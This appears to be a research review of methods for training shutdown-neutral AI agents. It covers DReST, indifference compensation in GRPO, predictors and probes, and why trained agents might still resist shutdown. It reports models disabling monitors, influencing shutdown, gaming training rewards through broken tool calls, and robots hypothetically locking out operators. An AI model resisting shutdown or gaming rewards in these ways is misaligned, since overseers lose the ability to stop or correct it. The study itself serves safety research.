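Dividing by $m$ puts all lengths on the same scale, so the robot's best short run, worth 4, and its best long run, worth 10, both count as 1. The term $(i-1)/k$ is the number of times the agent would have chosen each length so far if it had chosen them all equally often. The agent earns less than $c/m$ for a length it has chosen more often than this, and more than $c/m$ for a length it has chosen less often.

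Take two lengths, $\lambda=0.9$, and an agent that always gets the best score for the length it chooses. Its first run earns 1. In the second run, repeating the length earns $0.9^{1/2}\approx0.949$ and switching earns $0.9^{-1/2}\approx1.054$. If the agent chooses the long run with probability $q$ each time, it switches with probability $2q(1-q)$, so its expected total is about

$$1.949+0.105\times2q(1-q).$$

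This is highest at $q=\tfrac12$. The gain over two runs is small, but it grows with the length of the series. Over 32 runs, an agent that always chooses the same length earns about 15.9 in total, while one that mixes evenly earns about 32.7. An agent that could remember its choices would earn slightly more, about 32.9, by alternating. Alternating involves no randomness, so the trainers have to prevent the agent from remembering its earlier choices.

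Thornley and colleagues measure the two parts of POST separately. *Neutrality* is the Shannon entropy of the run lengths that a policy $\pi$ produces:

$$\text{neutrality}(\pi)=-\sum_{l}\Pr{}_{\pi}(l)\,\log_2\Pr{}_{\pi}(l).$$

With two lengths, it is 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one, about 0.88 for a 70–30 split and 1 for an even split. *Usefulness* is the average share of the best possible score that the agent achieves, given the length it chose:

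$$\text{usefulness}(\pi)=\sum_{l}\Pr{}_{\pi}(l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}(C\mid l)}{\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}(C\mid l)},$$

where $C$ is the score. If the robot mixes evenly and scores 4 out of 4 in short runs but only 5 out of 10 in long ones, its usefulness is 0.75. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of more than one run, a policy that maximises the expected DReST reward has the highest possible neutrality and usefulness.

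### What the method needs instead of a value estimate

DReST doesn't require an estimate of what an interrupted run would have earned if it had continued, but it does require $m$, the best score for each length, which can be very hard to calculate in a large task. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) notes that a rough approximation is enough, because the agent's choices have to be properly random but don't have to be exactly even.

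The formula supports this if the series is long. Suppose the trainers' figure for the best long run is half what it should be, so a perfect long run counts as 2 instead of 1. With 32 runs and $\lambda=0.9$, the best policy still chooses the long run only about 54% of the time, because the penalty for repeating a length grows quickly. With only two runs in the series, the best policy would choose the long run every time even if a perfect long run counted as just 1.12.

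The trainers must also give the agent a way to affect how long it runs, and record the result. They must be able to restart each task from an identical position, as in VinePPO, so the method suits simulations and written prompts. The repetition also takes training time, since the agent does one task 32 times instead of trying 32 different tasks.

Cullen and colleagues expected that a critic's estimates might keep swinging up and down, because the reward for an action now depends on earlier choices that the agent can't see. Training with a critic still worked in their experiments. The critic served only as a baseline, so its errors did not enter the reward.

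### Gridworld agents

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on simple agents that kept a table of action probabilities. In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent walks over a button that adds four more. The most valuable coin the agent can collect is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The agents learned to be useful and neutral, and they did not need many more runs than agents with an ordinary reward. But each agent learned only one grid, so the experiment could not show whether the behaviour carries over to new situations.

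Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 grids with designs that had not appeared in training. They used PPO and A2C with $\lambda=0.9$ and 32 runs in each series. Each network trained for 100 million steps. Other networks received the plain value of the coins as their reward. The averages over five random seeds were:

| Training | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
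|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The higher usefulness of the DReST agents surprised Cullen and colleagues, because the agents with the ordinary reward had done better on the training grids. The researchers suspect that choosing run lengths at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely. The two groups may also have faced tasks of different difficulty. Agents with the ordinary reward choose whichever length offers more coins, usually the longer one, while many of the DReST agents' runs are short and may be easier to do well.

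### Language models

The first version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, from April 2026, also reported results for a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. In an update on 7 October 2026, the researchers said that the order of the answer options had partly driven some of their earlier language-model results. They repeated the work with larger models, shuffled the options and had the models reason briefly before answering.

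The new training set has 2,048 prompts. Each describes a task scored from 0 to 10, and the model chooses when to stop and how good its work will be. In one example, the model can deliver an analysis scoring 5 or 3 after 50,000 steps, or one scoring 9 or 7 after 100,000 steps. DReST rewards it for choosing at random between the 5 and the 9. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt at once, treated them as a series, and averaged the reward over every possible order. They trained the model with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which has no critic.

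Four models trained to have no preference about when they stop scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality on 500 prompts about kinds of task that the training set did not include. Their usefulness stayed at 0.99 or higher. The same models trained with an ordinary reward scored at most 0.06 for neutrality. With only eight answers per prompt, a model equally likely to choose each option would score about 0.90 on average.

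A harder test was whether this training also changes choices between lotteries, which never appeared in the training prompts. In one example, the model has to summarise a legal case. There is a 65% chance that it will stop after 60,000 steps with a summary scoring 3, and a 35% chance that it will stop after 110,000 steps with one scoring 9. It can spend time on a script that changes these chances to 25% and 75%, but this lowers both scores by 2. The script raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50, yet it makes the result worse at each length, so a neutral model would decline. In a second set of 300 prompts, the gain in expected score was always small, between 0.25 and 0.6. The models chose to influence the shutdown in these percentages of answers:

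| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST shifted all four models' choices in the intended direction but left the models far from neutral. A fully neutral model would score 0 on both tests, but these models still accepted a loss to influence the shutdown in about two thirds or more of their answers on the main test. They did so less often when the gain was small. Under Neutrality+, the size of the gain should make no difference, so the models still seem to weigh expected scores to some extent.

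Several controls count against the possibility that part of the effect comes from DReST making a model's choices more random in general. When influencing the shutdown also lowered the expected score, the DReST models did it in only 3% to 8% of answers, compared with 2% to 6% for the models with the ordinary reward. On the small-gain test, the rates for Qwen and Granite fell from above 50% to below 50%, which added randomness alone can't cause. The evidence is weaker for the other two models, whose rates stayed above 70%, although those rates fell further than a general increase in randomness would predict.

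All of these are written answers to questions about an imagined shutdown. The researchers plan to test agents that use computers to carry out tasks.

### Interference that costs nothing

Neutrality+ only rules out giving something up to change the length of a run. An agent can still interfere with the shutdown if this improves its results at some length and makes them no worse at any other. In another control, influencing the shutdown had this effect, and the DReST models did it in 95% to 100% of answers. They would favor Carey's detour around the button state, worth 10.1 instead of 10, just as much if it was no worse in a run that ended early.

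The same gap applies to creating helpers. In a reply to a reader of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of the researchers concedes that POST doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents if this looks worthwhile at every run length. The researcher gives two reasons for hope. First, the easiest helper to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral. Second, a neutral agent won't give anything up to avoid an early shutdown by hiding its helpers, so people are likely to notice them.

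### Thorstad's objection about performance

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this kind of training imposes a high "safety tax", meaning that the agent performs worse in return for being safer. In his example, a run lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins. A DReST agent chooses at random between the two lengths however many coins the longer run offers, so there is no limit to how many it can lose. If the short run offers 2 coins and the long run 100, choosing each half the time earns 51 on average. An agent that chooses evenly between two lengths never loses more than half of the best possible total, but with ten lengths it can lose up to 90%.

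Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. This reasoning ignores how not paying affects his chances of going to jail. Likewise, the agent does the best it can at each run length and ignores its own influence on how long it runs.

The method is meant to make agents ignore their influence over when they stop, so the disagreement is about how much useful work depends on that influence. Thornley had already argued that a neutral agent can be useful because it acts like an ordinary agent that is certain it can't affect when it will stop. Such an agent still tries to do its job well, but it does worse on tasks where it should put effort into staying in operation. For example, if a robot has to interrupt its work to recharge its battery, recharging makes it do a little worse at every given run length.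 Under Neutrality+ it therefore wouldn't recharge, even if this meant finishing far less work.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss, and they plan to measure total performance in later work. Thorstad also doubts the loss is worth accepting, because he thinks the evidence that agents would resist shutdown in catastrophic situations is too weak.

### Hudson's objection about unlikely run lengths

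Hudson objects that an agent of this kind can base its choices on run lengths that almost never occur. Suppose the robot's run has a 0.999 probability of being the normal length and a 0.001 probability of lasting for years. Plan A is worth 10 in a normal run and 0 in a very long one. Plan B is worth 4 in a normal run and 20 in a very long one. An ordinary maximiser values the plans at 9.99 and about 4.02, so it chooses A. Under Neutrality+, with both lengths on the same scale, the robot adds each plan's two values without weighting them by probability. The totals are 10 for A and 24 for B, so it chooses B and nearly always gets 4 instead of 10.

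Hudson adds that this can also lead to incorrigible behaviour. If the robot loses 1 by locking the operators out in a normal run but gains 20 by doing so in a very long one, it has a reason to lock them out. Neutrality+ permits this because the robot is acting for the benefit within the long run, not to make a long run more likely.

One reply is that the scales can differ. POST doesn't specify how a point in a short run compares with a point in a long one, and Cullen and colleagues say the agent treats the probabilities of the lengths as fixed, but not necessarily equal. If the robot weights the normal run by 0.999 and the very long one by 0.001, it chooses plan A and has no reason to lock anyone out. But the weights must not depend on the robot's actions, or the robot would again gain by changing the probabilities. The weights could therefore be badly wrong in a situation the designers did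 not foresee.

DReST may also train agents to use the wrong weights, because dividing by $m$ makes the best run of every length count equally. It is unknown whether trained agents apply this scale to lotteries. The tests with language models can't show whether they do, because influencing the shutdown lowered the score at both lengths, so declining to influence it was right under any weights.

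## Where compensation could enter the training of language models

DReST does not use value estimates, but utility indifference needs one for every run that operators interrupt. A limited search of arXiv in October 2026 found no published attempt to train a language model with indifference compensation, and Hudson leaves training one on his transformed reward to future work. We can therefore judge whether this kind of training would work only from arithmetic and from experiments that trainers ran for other reasons, mostly to save computing power or to deal with faulty training runs.

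### Which stages produce a value estimate

A language model starts with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. This stage has no reward and therefore no continuation value to estimate. The model may still learn to predict how games, arguments and programming sessions end, since its training text contains many of them.

*Preference training* then teaches the model which answers people prefer. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. The reward model's score is a reward, not a value estimate. If a trainer gave the reward model half an answer, it would score only that half, but compensation requires the score that the finished answer would have received. Some methods fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a reward model.

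Value estimates appear when developers train the model with PPO. A critic estimates the final reward at every token, and the trainer uses changes in this estimate to decide which tokens to reinforce. Developers normally discard the critic after training.

Many recent systems use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) instead. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes GRPO as eliminating PPO's value function. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same task, and the trainer compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average for the group:

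$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The result is the attempt's *advantage*. Training makes every token in the attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), agent training keeps this update rule. The single answer becomes a series of actions and tool results, and only the tokens the model wrote enter the update.

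The group average is itself a value estimate, but only for the start of the task, so it doesn't measure how well a particular attempt is going halfway through. A trainer who drops the critic may not lose much, since the PPO critic that Chen and colleagues measured was hardly more accurate than such an average.

### An interrupted attempt in a group

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. Operators interrupt two of them, and the other six score 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The trainer has to decide how to treat the two unscored attempts. The figures below are derived from GRPO's formula, not from experiments. They omit division by the standard deviation, which rescales all the advantages in a group by the same factor.

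If the trainer scores the interruptions as 0, the group average is 3/8 = 0.375. Each interrupted attempt then has an advantage of −0.375, the same as a failed attempt. Training makes everything the model did in those attempts less likely, including leaving the button alone.

The trainer can instead exclude the interrupted attempts from both the average and the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The average is then 0.5, and the interrupted attempts have no effect on the update. Giving each of them a score of 0.5 would have the same result, because the average would be (3 + 0.5 + 0.5)/8 = 0.5 and their advantage would be zero. Exclusion therefore works like compensation equal to the average score of the finished attempts.

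The order of the two steps matters. If the trainer calculates the average with the zeros included and only then removes the interrupted attempts from the loss, the average stays at 0.375.

The last column of the table gives the chance of success at which training favours neither carrying on nor being interrupted. Training favours avoiding an interruption when the chance is higher than this, and causing one when it is lower.

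| Treatment of interrupted attempts | Group average | Advantage of successes | Advantage of failures | Advantage of interrupted attempts | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score them as 0 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Average with zeros, then drop from the loss | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | no update | 0.375 |
| Exclude from the average and the loss | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | no update | 0.5 |
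| Pay each its true value, here 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.4 and −0.4 | any |

Exclusion is right on average if operators interrupt attempts at random, but it can be far off for a single attempt. An attempt with a 0.9 chance of success gets 0.4 too little, and one with a 0.1 chance gets 0.4 too much.

Suppose the first of these has a 0.5 probability of being interrupted. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, so training favours disabling the button if this lowers the chance of success by less than 0.2. If interruptions score 0 instead, leaving the button alone is worth only 0.45, and training favours disabling it if this lowers the chance of success by less than 0.45. Exclusion therefore weakens the incentive to resist interruption without removing it, and it adds an incentive to get weak attempts interrupted.

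Excluding interrupted attempts also discards information. With exact compensation, the attempt that had reached a 0.9 chance of success gets an advantage of +0.4, so training reinforces the good actions taken before the interruption.

Scoring interruptions as 0 becomes more harmful as the model improves. Suppose all six finished attempts succeed. The average is then 0.75, and the interrupted attempts have an advantage of −0.75, or −1.73 after dividing by the standard deviation, compared with −0.77 in the original group. The scores now differ only by whether operators interrupted the attempt, so a model that has mastered the task would learn only to avoid interruptions. Excluding the interrupted attempts leaves six equal scores, which produce no update.

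### What trainers do with runs that end early

Trainers already deal with many runs that end for reasons unrelated to the model's work. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit of early training runs for a coding model. About 16% of the runs had at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated computer environment where the agent works.

The training system in *Rufus-Air* (2026) records why each run ended, so the trainer can tell a completed task from an exhausted budget or a technical failure. It could also record when an operator shut the run down.

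*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) removes runs with server faults before it calculates the group average, because removing them afterwards would leave the false failures in the average. It also warns that if the model causes a fault that is wrongly attributed to the server, excluding the run makes the group look better than it was. It kept no count of the removed runs, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

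The most thoroughly tested case is the length limit. In *DAPO*'s experiments, the model could write up to 20,480 tokens, and by default an answer that reached the limit received a punitive reward. *DAPO* argues that this penalises sound reasoning for being long. Masking these answers, or removing them from the loss, raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36. *DAPO* doesn't say whether the masked answers are also left out of the group average. The formula for the mask in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) removes them from the loss and its token count, but doesn't settle this question either.

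The derivation predicts that, as a side effect, a model that is doing badly gains by writing until it reaches the limit, because a wrong answer counts against it and an overlong one doesn't. Later results are consistent with this. In *VL Norm* (2025), masking produced the longest answers, probably because it removed the penalty on them. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found substantial benefits from masking with a limit of 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 20,000, models trained with masking tended to write longer answers, and the mask mostly removed unproductive ones. Neither result proves that the models wrote to the limit to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer, because masking also removes the penalty on long but sound answers.

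Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, provides a clearer case. *real time rl for composer* explains that when Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, it originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. This is what the derivation predicts for attempts with poor prospects, and it shows that the incentive can be strong enough to change the behaviour of a working product.

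Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. A trainer can't do the same for shutdowns, because scoring every interruption as a failure gives the model a reason to resist. DAPO's other measure for long answers, a penalty that grows over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit, wouldn't work for shutdowns either. Developers want the model to avoid the length limit but to be indifferent to shutdown. To make it indifferent, they need an estimate of how well each interrupted attempt was going.

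A very low score for runs that end early can also distort the scores of the other runs. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) trained a model to do the purchasing for a simulated food wholesaler over 90 days. In one version of the training, a crashed run counted as a loss of $65,000. When a single run crashed, the surviving runs from the same starting point received an average advantage of +15.32, even when they earned over $3,000 less than the comparison run.

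The share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69% over four updates. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the inflated advantages rewarded very long outputs that barely avoided a crash. When they instead scored each run as 1 if it beat the comparison run and 0 otherwise, 94% finished.

### Paying the predicted outcome

The nearest thing to compensation in language-model training is a method for saving computing power. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) describes a predictor, Precog-RM, that estimates during a run whether the agent will succeed. When the predictor's confidence is high enough, the trainer stops the run and assigns the predicted outcome as the reward. GRPO then uses this reward like any other.

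The predictor converts each action and each response from the environment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small network combines these lists into one summary of the run so far. The trainer compares this summary with the average summaries of successful and failed runs on the same task. The closer the summary is to the average for successful runs, the higher the estimated chance of success.

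Gill and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on simulated customer service for a shop. They used groups of 16 attempts and repeated each setup three times. The untrained model solved 20.8% of the test tasks, and ordinary GRPO raised this to 35.0%.

In the most cautious setup, at least four attempts in each group ran to the end, and the trainer stopped others only when the predictor was more than 80% confident. This saved 10.1% of the computation and reached 35.6%. A less cautious setup, with example runs from another model and no minimum number of finished attempts, saved 47.3% and reached 31.9%. Lowering its confidence threshold to 70% saved 63.0% but reached only 28.3%, about half of the usual improvement. Differences of around three points are hard to interpret with three repetitions, since the baseline had a standard deviation of 3.6.

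Training can therefore tolerate many estimated rewards. For indifference, however, the trainer introduces an error by rounding the prediction to set the compensation. A run with an estimated 0.8 chance of success receives 1, which is 0.2 too much even if the estimate is exact. Giving the run 0.8 instead would easily remove this error.

The predictor was also somewhat overconfident. In separate tests on customer-service tasks, its predictions were correct for 84% of the runs it stopped at a threshold of 90%, and for 74% of those it stopped at 80%.

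Gill and colleagues argue that the predicted rewards do not bias comparisons within a group, because average rewards during training were similar to those of ordinary GRPO. The test scores are better evidence for this. If the averages include the predicted rewards, a biased predictor would bias them too, so they can't rule out bias.

Using the predictor for shutdowns would be harder. Precog-RM stops runs whose outcomes it can predict with confidence, whereas operators may stop a run whose outcome it can't predict. On a set of simulated medical cases, its mid-run predictions were close to chance. In tests on complete runs, it worked no better than an untrained version on a kind of task missing from its training. It also needs finished examples of both success and failure on each task, so it would misjudge a forbidden shortcut if operators always stopped the runs that used it.

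Gill and colleagues train the predictor beforehand as a separate model. One advantage is that updates to the language model can't change the predictor's parameters. The language model could still learn to make its actions look like those of successful runs. The predictor scores the run after each action, so the language model's actions also influence whether the trainer stops the run. The experiment didn't measure whether the model learned to seek or avoid being stopped.

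### Continuing from the interrupted state

A trainer who can restore the state just before an interruption can continue the run from there instead of predicting what would have happened. VinePPO continues from partial written solutions in this way, but for an agent the trainer would also have to restore files, running programs and anything else the agent's actions have changed.

Some of the infrastructure exists. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the sandboxes DeepSeek uses to train its models. An agent can save a snapshot of the sandbox's disk at any point, and the system can later restore it as a new sandbox. DeepSeek uses these snapshots to build training environments, and a trainer could also use them to continue an interrupted run. The snapshots don't cover anything outside the sandbox.

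Bansal and colleagues have trained a model from saved states of the wholesale simulation. They replayed earlier runs up to a day between 60 and 85, then had the model continue each run through day 90 four times. All four continuations faced the same later random events as the original run, so differences in profit came from the model's decisions. After four updates with 16 continuations each, the model earned $1,489 more per quarter on a business it had not seen, but the improvement is uncertain because the standard error was $1,133. The experiment shows that continuing from saved states is practical, but it was designed to improve purchasing and doesn't test compensation.

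For compensation, one continuation per interrupted run may be enough. A run with a 0.9 chance of success would receive compensation of 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.9. The compensation for any single run may be far from 0.9, but the model can't predict the error, so it has nothing to gain by seeking or avoiding the interruption. A critic's errors, however, can persist from run to run.

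In a simulator, the trainer could therefore interrupt the run, let a hidden copy continue from just before the press, and give the interrupted run the copy's score. With one copy, this takes no more computation than an uninterrupted run. Averaging more continuations makes training less noisy but takes more computation. If operators interrupt two of eight attempts halfway through, one continuation for each adds about 14% to the computation needed to generate the group, and four for each add about 57%.

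If the model can ignore the shutdown request, compensation alone doesn't teach it to obey. Obeying and carrying on both earn 0.9 on average, so the trainer would also have to penalise ignoring the request. Carey's detour also remains a problem, because the copy starts from the point of interruption.

The search found no published test of this procedure. The procedure would work only in training environments that a trainer can copy, and the model might behave differently when the task and the shutdown are real.

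### Reading a value from the model's activations

Even when training has no critic, the model may contain an estimate of its own chances of success. A *probe* is a small classifier used to look for such information in a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Gill and colleagues cite 2026 work by Sun and others that used a model's activations to recover signals of whether its reasoning was correct.

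A probe takes little extra compute to run because the model computes the activations anyway, though training it requires finished runs. In principle, its estimate is also closer than a separate critic's to the agent's own expectation, which Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula requires. But a probe can predict success from information that plays no part in the model's choices. It might, for example, detect that a problem is easy even though the model chooses its next action the same way for easy and hard problems. To show that the model uses the estimate, researchers would have to change the relevant activations and see whether the model's choices change.

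If a trainer uses a probe to set compensation during training, every update to the model also changes the activations that the probe reads. The probe may gradually become inaccurate, and training will reinforce any behaviour that raises its estimate of the chance of success in runs that end in an interruption. The trainer could retrain the probe regularly on uninterrupted runs, but those runs would still contain no examples of anything that operators always stop. Whether compensation based on a probe would make a model less likely to resist shutdown is untested.

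### State values before and after an action

Hudson's transformation requires a value for every action, whether or not anyone interrupts that action. For a language model, Hudson suggests using the state values of the text before and after the action.

Suppose the estimated chance of success is 0.6 before the model writes a command, 0.7 after one possible command, and 0.5 after another. The commands change the estimate by +0.1 and −0.1. Subtracting the same 0.6 from both doesn't affect which one scores higher.

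Hudson's agent receives its reward before the action takes effect, so the trainer has to read the second value after the model writes the command but before the computer runs it. The estimator has to predict from the text alone whether the command will work and what would happen if the model refused any request to stop.

This method depends on telling whether an action raises or lowers the chance of success, and the ordinary PPO critic that Wang and colleagues tested did this no better than chance. Such errors would affect the reward for every action, whereas with ordinary compensation they would affect only interrupted runs. The constant bonus would still train the model to accept updates, but the rest of its training could become close to random.

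An agent's actions may be easier to judge than steps in a proof, because a single command can decide whether a task succeeds. Hudson has tested the trained version only in gridworlds. Applying it to a language model would take a lot of compute, because it requires a large critic and several sampled actions at each step.

### A critic kept after training

A developer could also keep the critic after deploying the model, but this would make a difference only if the critic influenced what the system does.

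One way is to let the model propose several actions and have the critic choose among them. The developer could then add compensation to the critic's score for any action that might lead to a shutdown, so that the action scores the same whether or not the shutdown happens. This would make the system more like a Q-learning agent. It would also expose every choice to the critic's errors and require running a second large network all the time.

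Training can also continue during use, as it does at Cursor, which trains Composer on data from real users. When a user stops Composer halfway through a task, the trainer has to either score that run or leave it out. Continuing the run from the same point would require copying the user's project and simulating the user's later replies, so an estimate from a critic or an outside predictor may be the only practical source of compensation.

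A stop is also evidence about the quality of the work, because users are more likely to stop a model that is making mistakes. Full compensation would remove this evidence from the reward, so the model might not learn to avoid mistakes. A trainer could penalize mistakes separately, for instance by asking users why they stopped the model, but the penalty would have to depend on the work and not on the stop. No published study has tested either use of a deployed critic for shutdown.

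### Compensation stated in a prompt

Telling a model about compensation in a prompt takes much less compute than training it with compensation, but it is a different intervention. In training, the trainer changes the reward for interrupted runs, and the resulting updates change the model's parameters. The model needs no information about the compensation. A prompt provides no compensating reward and doesn't change the parameters. Its effect depends on how the model has already learned to respond to such text, and it lasts only while the text remains in the model's input.

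In Hudson's experiment with three language models, the prompt for the transformed goal told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it. The prompt didn't mention a reward, a bonus or the value of refusing an update. The rate of disabling the monitor fell from 87.5% to 3.1% for Kimi-K2.5, from 100% to 0% for GLM-5-Turbo, and from 32.8% to 0% for GPT-OSS-120B, which often refused the task.

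The original prompt also gave the models the goal of passing the tests without getting caught by the monitor, and the transformed prompt left this out. Some of the drop may have come from no longer asking the models to avoid being caught. Hudson didn't include a condition that kept the original goal and simply told the models to leave the monitor on, which would have helped separate these effects.

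A more informative experiment would promise the model a score if operators stop it, say nothing about whether it should interfere, and vary the size of the score. A model that takes the promise into account when planning should resist shutdown when the promised score is well below what it expects from finishing the task, leave the shutdown button alone when the two are about equal, and try to cause a shutdown when the promised score is much higher. If the model behaves the same whatever the score, the prompt is probably working as an instruction and not as compensation.

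## Whether an indifferent training signal produces an indifferent agent

Suppose a trainer credits every interrupted run with exactly what it would have earned. The training signal is then indifferent to shutdown, but operators need the trained network to be indifferent too. The argument that it will be has three premises:

1. Training gives no advantage to avoiding shutdown.
2. A trained agent acquires only the tendencies that training favours.
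3. Those tendencies carry over to deployment.

If all three premises hold, the agent will not resist shutdown. Nobody has published an experiment that trains a language model with compensation, so there is no direct test of the whole argument, but there is evidence about each premise.

### No advantage is not a disadvantage

A perfectly compensated reward doesn't teach an agent to avoid shutdown, but it may not unteach it either. Suppose the robot disables its button with probability $q$, and write $R_d$ and $R_l$ for the average rewards for disabling the button and leaving it alone. In policy-gradient training, the average push on the log-odds of disabling the button is proportional to

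$$q(1-q)(R_d-R_l).$$

If disabling the button loses nothing, the robot's reward is 10 whether or not it disables the button, and the push from training is zero. A robot that starts out disabling the button 60% of the time will, on average, keep doing so. If disabling the button lowers the reward by 1, the push is −0.24 when the probability of disabling it, $q$, is 0.6, but only about −0.01 when $q=0.01$. Training therefore weakens the habit much more slowly when it is rare.

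A language model may pick up a tendency to interfere with its off switch from pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. Compensation prevents the reward from strengthening this tendency. To weaken it, the trainer must make interference reduce the agent's reward, and the agent must try interfering often enough to learn from the loss.

The first premise can also be true merely because the training tasks never involve a shutdown. An agent that restarts a crashed program, or finds another way when a tool fails, finishes more tasks than one that gives up, so training reinforces getting past obstacles. A shutdown halfway through a task is another obstacle, so the agent may resist it even though it was never rewarded for avoiding one. Adding a few compensated shutdowns to training would help only if the network learned to tell them apart from the many obstacles it should overcome.

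Thorstad doubts that agents would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake, but he accepts the concern that current training includes few shutdown requests. He agrees that including many would make agents safer.

### What the network takes from the reward

The second premise is ambiguous, because the behaviour that training favours can come from many different goals or from none. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) cites Alex Turner's argument that a trained agent may not learn to optimise its training reward. In policy-gradient training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and those computations may have been about the task rather than the reward.

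Compensation consists of reward, so it matters whether the agent cares about reward. Consider three robots whose trainers credited each shutdown with 10:

- The first values the reward itself. The credit makes up for a shutdown as long as the robot expects to receive it, which it may not after deployment, when nobody is keeping score.
- The second values finished parts. A 10 in the training log doesn't finish a part, so this robot would choose as the uncompensated robot did and disable the button.
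- The third has only habits, such as walking to the bench and starting work. It doesn't weigh shutdown against anything.

Training would change the second robot, however. It would get less reward for disabling the button than for leaving it alone, so the updates would weaken whatever had led it to disable the button. A robot that cares only about finished parts can stay that way through this training only if it rarely encounters a button.

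Turner's claim therefore undermines the theorem about maximisers but not the updates, which work whether or not the agent wants the compensation. Hudson makes a similar reply for his transformation, but the reply is weaker for ordinary compensation, because training then consistently teaches only that interfering wastes a little reward. A network could learn this about one button and still value finished parts everywhere else.

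There is now some evidence that language models come to act on what they believe is rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the program that grades the model rewards one style of code and the company's leadership prefers another, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy used the first style in 80% of its answers and the second copy used it in 20%, the *grader gap* would be 60 points. A model that ignored both the grader's and the leadership's preferences would have a gap of about zero.

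They applied this to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as the user and the company's leadership, the gaps stayed comparatively flat and near zero. In two tests, the late model's honesty also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

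As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit faulty rewards. Its grader gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results count against a simple reading of Turner, in which reward shapes a network but the network never comes to respond to reward itself. They don't show that the models want reward for its own sake, because the definition of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues use also covers a model that pleases the grader to protect some other aim. Either kind of reward-seeking brings both a benefit and a risk for compensation. A model that expects full credit for interrupted runs may accept interruption, but it could stop accepting it as soon as it concludes that nobody is grading it.

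### Whether the tendency carries over

An agent can behave perfectly in training, where all its feedback is correct, and still competently pursue an unintended goal in a new situation. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The standard example comes from the video game CoinRun, in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

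The same thing could happen with compensated shutdowns. Suppose the robot learns to value finished parts and to leave red buttons alone. In training, it behaves exactly like an indifferent robot. In a new workshop, the operators shut robots down by telephone. The robot still values finished parts and hasn't learned to leave telephones alone, so it has a reason to block the call.

Krakovna and Kramar show how common such failures could be under some strong assumptions. They consider every goal that fits the agent's behaviour in training and assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them. They then put the agent in a situation from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. It can either shut down or move among states it can revisit.

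Take any goal for which shutting down is best, and swap the value it gives to shutdown with the value it gives to one of the states the agent can revisit. The altered goal fits the training data equally well, because training covered neither state. But an agent with the altered goal keeps running, since it can collect the larger value repeatedly, provided that it doesn't discount the future too heavily. If there are $n$ such states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that don't, so the share of goals that avoid shutdown is at least

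$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

With nine states, that is 90%. The proof also assumes that no state has a negative value and that the agent has learned a goal.

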